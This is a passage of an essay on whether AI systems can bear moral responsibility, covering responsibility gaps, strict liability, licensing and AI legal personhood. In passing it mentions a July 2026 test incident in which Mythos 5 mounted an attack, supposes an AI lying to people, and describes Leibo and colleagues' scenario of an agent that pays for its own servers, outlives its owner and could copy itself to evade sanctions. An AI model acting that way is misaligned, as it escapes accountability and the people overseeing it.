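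Véliz's argument would also seem to rule out corporations, which feel nothing. Courtenage argues that responsibility doesn't require consciousness, since we blame and boycott companies while knowing that they have no experiences. He adds that consciousness is not enough for responsibility either, since young children and people with dementia have it. A defender of Véliz can reply that a company at least has conscious members who understand what harm is.

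Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, avoids that reply by arguing for moral agents that contain no consciousness at all. Semler asks whether each capacity that moral agency requires needs experience. Action requires beliefs and desires, but many of these have no particular feel. Someone can believe that Switzerland is a country, and so take her passport to Zurich, without the belief feeling like anything. She can also want a marker for the whiteboard without feeling any longing. The concepts of equality and democracy do not seem to depend on feeling either.

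Pain is a harder case. A doctor who has never had a terrible headache can still understand how bad a patient's headaches are and why it would be wrong to leave them untreated. Véliz could answer that the doctor has felt other pains. Semler maintains that moral understanding, too, is possible without consciousness. List's view allows this defence, but he does not make it himself. He says that consciousness is unnecessary for responsibility, without examining moral understanding in this detail.

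Robert Sparrow raised a different problem in 2007, in work on autonomous weapons that List quotes. He argued that we cannot hold a machine responsible because we cannot punish it, since punishment requires something that can suffer. Bhargava and Velasquez make a similar point about a self-driving car that kills somebody. They say that punishing the car by infecting its software with a virus would be about as productive as shooting arrows into the sky to punish it for a tornado.

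Courtenage replies that we punish companies although they experience nothing. That is true, but when a company pays a fine, people feel it, usually the shareholders, and an AI system contains no such people. Whether this difference matters depends on what the punishment is for. If the point is that wrongdoers ought to suffer, punishing an unfeeling machine achieves nothing. But punishment could still deter a system that has goals and can foresee that a penalty would frustrate them, because the system would have a reason to avoid the penalty whether or not it would feel bad. List's view allows this reply, though it would only work for systems that plan ahead and keep their goals for long enough.

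List does give consciousness an important role in answering a different question, which is what beings matter morally in their own right. If sophisticated agency were enough, a sufficiently advanced company or AI system would deserve the same moral status as a person. He wants to avoid that result without declaring that only humans count, which would be arbitrary and would exclude animals. He proposes that a being matters in itself only if it is phenomenally conscious or has the potential to be. Babies meet this condition, and he thinks many animals do too. He leaves open whether meeting it is sufficient.

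List needs a further premise about the brain to rule out consciousness in corporations and current AI systems. He believes that consciousness occurs only in systems that, like the mammalian cortex, integrate information to a high degree through massive internal feedback. Companies and conventional computers do not work this way. He relies on integrated information theory, associated with the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch, though he thinks other theories might support the same conclusion. The theory is controversial, and some AI systems would be more plausible candidates under theories that tie consciousness to what a system does with information.

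List does not rule out conscious AI. He thinks computers with a more brain-like structure might have the necessary feedback, and that attempts to simulate a human brain could therefore raise serious ethical questions. The simulation example fits integrated information theory less well than the first example does. According to the theory, consciousness depends on the machine's physical organization, so even a perfectly faithful simulation would not be conscious if it ran on ordinary chips.

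If List is right on both questions, something can have moral status without being responsible for its actions, or be responsible without having moral status. A baby matters in itself but is not yet a moral agent, while an unconscious AI system could be a moral agent, and so to blame for what it did, without mattering in itself. We could then condemn it for lying to us and still delete it without wronging it. Companies are already in a similar position, since List thinks they do not matter in themselves either, but closing one can still wrong the people in it.

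## Would holding AI systems responsible close the gaps in responsibility?

List has a practical reason for wanting some AI systems to answer for what they do. He expects them to cause harms for which nobody fully answers, as some companies have. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, and List adapts his definition from Johannes Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019). A harmful act creates a gap if three things are true:

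- A "merely minimal agent" did it, meaning something that can form beliefs and act but cannot be responsible.
- No one is responsible for it.
- If a human being had done it, that person would have been responsible.

List changes the second condition to require only that no one else be *fully* responsible, which widens the definition considerably. If three people each bear a little of the blame for a harm, Himmelreich would not call this a gap, but List might.

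### The ferry and the diagnosis

List takes his main example from Pettit. On 6 March 1987 the car ferry Herald of Free Enterprise left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. It flooded and capsized within minutes, and almost two hundred people died. A judicial inquiry held the captain, the first officer and an assistant bosun partly responsible, but also blamed the "disease of sloppiness" throughout the company's management, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *North Sea Disaster Probe Cites Ferry Line's 'Sloppiness'*. There was arguably no gap under Himmelreich's wording, because some people were responsible, but there was one under List's, since the mistakes of three crew members do not account for the way the company ran its ships.

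List says that the gap arose because the law did not treat the company as a responsible agent, which is not quite right. Prosecutors charged the company and seven individuals with manslaughter, and the trial collapsed in 1990 for lack of evidence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Manslaughter Trial in '87 British Ferry Disaster Collapses*. The law did recognise the company, but courts could convict it of manslaughter only if a "directing mind", a senior individual who embodied the company, was guilty too, according to the official *Explanatory Notes* to Britain's corporate manslaughter act of 2007. Under that act, a court can convict an organization for a gross failure in the way its senior managers ran it, without finding any one of them guilty, which is close to what List and Pettit wanted.

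The ferry company had directors who could understand a warning about bow doors, so the law only had to recognise a capacity that already existed. An AI system may have no such capacity. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias describes a program that looks for lung cancer cells in microscope images, for use where there is no experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this meant more false alarms. Suppose that it wrongly reports cancer and a surgeon removes part of a healthy lung. Suppose also that the developers tested the program properly, the regulator checked the tests, and the clinic followed the instructions. No person or organisation seems to be at fault, and the program is at most a minimal agent.

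This is a gap only if a person who made the same mistake would have been negligent, for instance by mistaking a smear of dye for a tumour. If a careful pathologist would have misread the same ambiguous slide, the pathologist would not be to blame, and the patient has simply been unlucky. AI systems do sometimes fail in ways that no competent person would, so gaps of this kind are possible. But they are only some of the cases in which an AI system does harm even though everyone took care.

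### Does unpredictability excuse anyone?

Matthias argues that people are responsible only for what they control, and that a machine's manual transfers control from the maker to the user by specifying what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the maker is responsible. Otherwise the user is. A machine that continues to learn after the sale upsets this arrangement, because it changes its own rules in ways that neither the maker nor the user can foresee. It also has to make mistakes to learn. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The maker could not have predicted this, so Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the maker responsible. Society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

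List accepts that there can be gaps in responsibility, but he denies, though only in passing, that unpredictability alone excuses makers and operators. His reason is probably that people must take due care before they put a system into operation, and that releasing a system they know they cannot predict is itself a choice.

Himmelreich argues this more fully, using the example of a commander who orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The commander did not control that particular bombing. But Himmelreich holds that you control an outcome if you can give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, the outcome would occur if you gave the order and would not occur if you didn't. The outcome can be a risk. The commander controlled the risk of the drone bombing anyone, because there would have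 been no such risk if the drone had been kept on the ground. Likewise, the clinic controls whether its patients run the risk of a false alarm, though not which patient gets one. In the July 2026 incident, the testers may not have foreseen Mythos 5's attack, but they chose the conditions that allowed it.

This is a good answer to Matthias, who thinks statistical predictions don't help us decide who is responsible, but it does not close every gap. If the program catches enough cancers to justify its false alarms, the clinic controlled the risk and was right to take it, so we have nothing to blame the clinic for. Himmelreich allows for this because he thinks someone can be responsible without being blameworthy, and may only have to explain what they did and perhaps apologize.

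### Adding up human responsibility

According to List, people are responsible for an AI system's actions only to the extent that they played one of three roles:

- an enacting role, such as that of an operator who knowingly and willingly uses the system
- an authorizing role, such as that of an owner, provider or regulator
- a design role, such as that of a manufacturer, software designer or policy maker

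Each person is responsible for how well they played their own part, and List sees no guarantee that these shares of responsibility will add up to what we would assign to one person who had done it all. The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, shows how this can happen. In the 1980s it massively overdosed six patients, three of whom eventually died. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) includes software errors, poor testing, exaggerated claims about reliability and a bad interface among the causes. One operator had seen so many cryptic error messages that she learned to ignore them. Investigators found it hard to blame any single person. The machine was not autonomous in List's sense, so this kind of shortfall can also occur without AI.

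Bhargava and Velasquez think the idea of a shortfall is confused, because a bad act does not generate a particular amount of responsibility that we must then assign to somebody. Whether anyone is responsible for the act is a separate question, and sometimes no one is.

They are right that harm alone does not show there is a gap in responsibility, and List agrees in the case of hurricanes. His definition compares the responsibility people actually bear with what a person would have borne for the same act, so it does not assume that every harm carries a fixed amount of responsibility. But it is not obvious why that comparison should matter. We would blame a person because a person could have known better. If the program could not have known better, nothing seems to be missing when it isn't responsible. Himmelreich concedes that, under his definition, gaps also arise when animals do harm, and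 he hesitates to say that gaps are bad in themselves.

Incentives provide a better reason to close the gaps. If nobody answers for what AI systems do, companies can save money by giving them risky decisions. Bhargava and Velasquez discuss a similar argument about corporations, and reply that people who set up a company to escape blame are responsible for doing so. That reply works for deliberate schemers, but not for a clinic that replaces its pathologist with a program just to save money, and then worries less about errors because the patients bear the consequences. However, making somebody pay for the errors is enough to change the clinic's behaviour, even if nobody is blameworthy.

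### List's licensing rule

List proposes that regulators permit autonomous AI systems in high-stakes settings only if structures ensure that the systems, or at least their legal representatives, are fit to be held responsible for what the systems do. To get a licence, an applicant would have to show that the system meets his three conditions, that its legal representatives take on full responsibility, or both. Regulators might also require assets, financial guarantees or insurance to cover fines and compensation. Society would decide which settings count as high-stakes.

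List suggests strict liability where it is unrealistic to build a responsible system. Owners or operators would pay for any harm the system did, even if nobody could show fault, negligence or intention. He expects this to encourage safer systems and lead owners to buy insurance. He also discusses an "ethical black box", proposed by Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would let investigators reconstruct how a system reached a decision.

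No current system clearly meets the three conditions, so for now the rule would mostly determine which people or firms must pay. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* (2022), Michael Da Silva objects both to requiring moral agency and to transferring liability.

He argues that requiring moral agency would deprive patients of useful tools. Doctors often misdiagnose, and a program could do better without being a moral agent. Regulators could monitor it and take it off the market if it became dangerous. This seems right, and it would be a serious problem for List if moral agency were the only way to get a licence. But his rule would let the clinic use an amoral program as long as somebody accepted liability. The objection therefore depends on Da Silva's argument against transferring liability in this way.

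List thinks it is unfair to fill these gaps with strict liability. A gap exists only where nobody is fully responsible, so anyone who takes on full liability bears more than their share. He adds that familiar forms of strict liability, such as liability for contaminated food, cover much smaller harms than an errant military strike.

List invites this complaint when he speaks of a "full transfer of responsibility", because nobody becomes guilty by signing a contract. But a party can owe compensation without being guilty. The patient has already lost part of a lung, and if neither the developer nor the clinic pays, the least responsible party bears the whole cost. A company can also spread the cost across its customers. The complaint is stronger in war, where an individual officer could not compensate the victims and might be punished for something he did not control.

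Da Silva also sees no natural candidate to take on the liability. A company is made up of its members, some of whom have agreed to answer for it. Nobody has that relationship to an AI system, and if a tool keeps adapting after the sale, neither the programmer nor the hospital may be able to keep track of it. But strict liability does not generally require such a relationship. The keeper of a tiger, for example, has to pay for the injuries it causes. A licence could also supply the missing agreement by requiring a firm to accept liability in return for permission to use the system. Da Silva anticipates this reply and thinks the only plausible version would make those who answer for a company answer for its AI as well, which is just corporate responsibility. He may be right, but that only makes the rule less novel.

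Da Silva's suggestion of no-fault insurance is harder to answer. A fund could compensate everyone injured by medical AI without making anybody liable, and would probably pay patients more reliably than a lawsuit. It would also give developers less reason to be careful, unless it charged more to those whose systems caused more injuries. In that case, it would look much like the insurance in List's proposal. Patients might still want somebody to explain what went wrong, which a fund alone would not provide. Da Silva admits that such schemes may not suit every setting, but one setting where they work well is enough to show that List's condition should not apply to every setting.

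In a footnote, List describes another possibility, which he credits to a reviewer. In negligence cases, courts judge conduct by an objective standard, whether or not the defendant personally understood it. A court could therefore find that an AI system had acted unreasonably, although it understood nothing, and make whoever deployed it pay, much as employers pay for their employees' negligence. This fits the definition of a gap better than strict liability does. The clinic would pay if the program mistook a smear of dye for a tumour, but not if it misread a slide that a careful pathologist would also have misread.

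### Should an AI system be a legal person?

The law could let victims sue an AI system itself instead of a human or a company. The system would then need legal personhood, a package of powers, permissions and duties that implies nothing about moral worth. A university, for example, can employ staff, sign contracts and own buildings because these powers help it serve society. List calls such rights derivative. He would grant them to AI systems, along with legal personhood, only if this promoted the interests of beings who matter in themselves, chiefly humans. He suspects it would not while the systems' autonomy remains limited.

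In 2017 a European Parliament report recommended that the European Commission explore making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. Critics, including the roboticist Noel Sharkey, objected that manufacturers were trying to absolve themselves. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, Jan Wasserziehr has a similar worry about treating AI as a moral agent at all. He thinks humanizing these systems makes it easier for their creators to dodge responsibility.

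List answers that makers of an AI system with legal personhood would still be responsible for their own roles, just as a company's directors are. This is convincing about blame but less so about compensation. When a company cannot pay its debts, its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. A manufacturer might seek the same protection by setting up a risky system as a legal person with little money and leaving victims to sue the system. List's demand for assets or insurance is therefore essential to stop manufacturers from using personhood to avoid paying victims. The European Parliament decided in 2020 that AI systems did not need legal personality.

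Two more recent proposals do not depend on moral agency. Fourie classifies agency by whether it is moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight combinations. For instance, the legal agency of a corporation is conventional, while that of an individual AI system is controversial. He defines legal agency as a legal person's ability to create, alter or end rights and duties through its actions. Young children are legal persons but have little of this ability. He suggests considering legal agency for AI systems whose behaviour we cannot adequately trace to a human decision, in addition to the responsibility of developers, owners and deployers. He leaves open which duties such a system would have and how to enforce them.

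In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) say more about enforcement. They regard personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart and reassemble for different purposes, so an AI system could be sued without having the right to vote. They think it is unhelpful to ask what an AI system really is, which is where List starts.

Leibo and colleagues' main example is an AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms somebody, there is no owner to sue. Maritime law deals with a similar problem by letting courts arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owners are out of reach. They suggest that courts could seize an agent's funds or "arrest" its software. They also draw on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that slave owners gave their slaves for doing business, which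 capped the owner's liability. A modern version would require an AI agent to have registered capital or insurance.

They recognise a weakness in the comparison with ships. An AI agent might copy itself and continue operating under another name, which a ship cannot do. They therefore want agents to register under persistent identities, and they want providers of the underlying models to refuse service to sanctioned agents.

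A possibly simpler alternative is to require every AI system to have a human or corporate sponsor. Leibo and colleagues object that owners may die, hide behind shell companies or argue that they could not have foreseen what their agent did. Strict liability solves the last problem, because it applies regardless of what the owner foresaw. But it does not help with agents whose owners nobody can find, which Leibo and colleagues expect to become common. If they do, the case for suing the agent itself becomes much stronger, though a lawsuit will help victims only if the agent has assets to seize.

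### "The algorithm did it"

List says that nobody should escape the consequences of a harmful act on the grounds that "the algorithm did it". Air Canada tried something close to this defence in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused the discount because its policy did not allow applications after purchase, and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that argument "a remarkable submission". It held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest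 and fees.

The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was an easy one. Air Canada had put the chatbot on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make its answers accurate, so there was no responsibility gap to close. The lung patient is in a worse position because everyone did take care. A negligence claim would therefore probably fail, which makes strict liability much more important.

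The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, will extend strict liability to much more software. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. The injured person still has to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect, although courts can presume this in some cases where technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. If the cancer program's makers openly stated its rate of false alarms, one more false alarm might not count as a defect. Matthias's argument from unpredictability also still applies in a limited form, because manufacturers can avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect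 given the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes this defence.

List's version of strict liability is broader because it would make owners or operators pay for any harm, whether or not the system was defective. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made negligence involving AI easier to prove, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Negligence claims against a clinic or hospital therefore still depend mainly on national law.

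In the United States, Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its government bodies from recognizing AI as a legal person in 2024. These laws block the proposals to sue the system itself, but not List's transfer of liability to people or companies. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they took reasonable care, so a patient who sued the clinic for negligence could lose even there.
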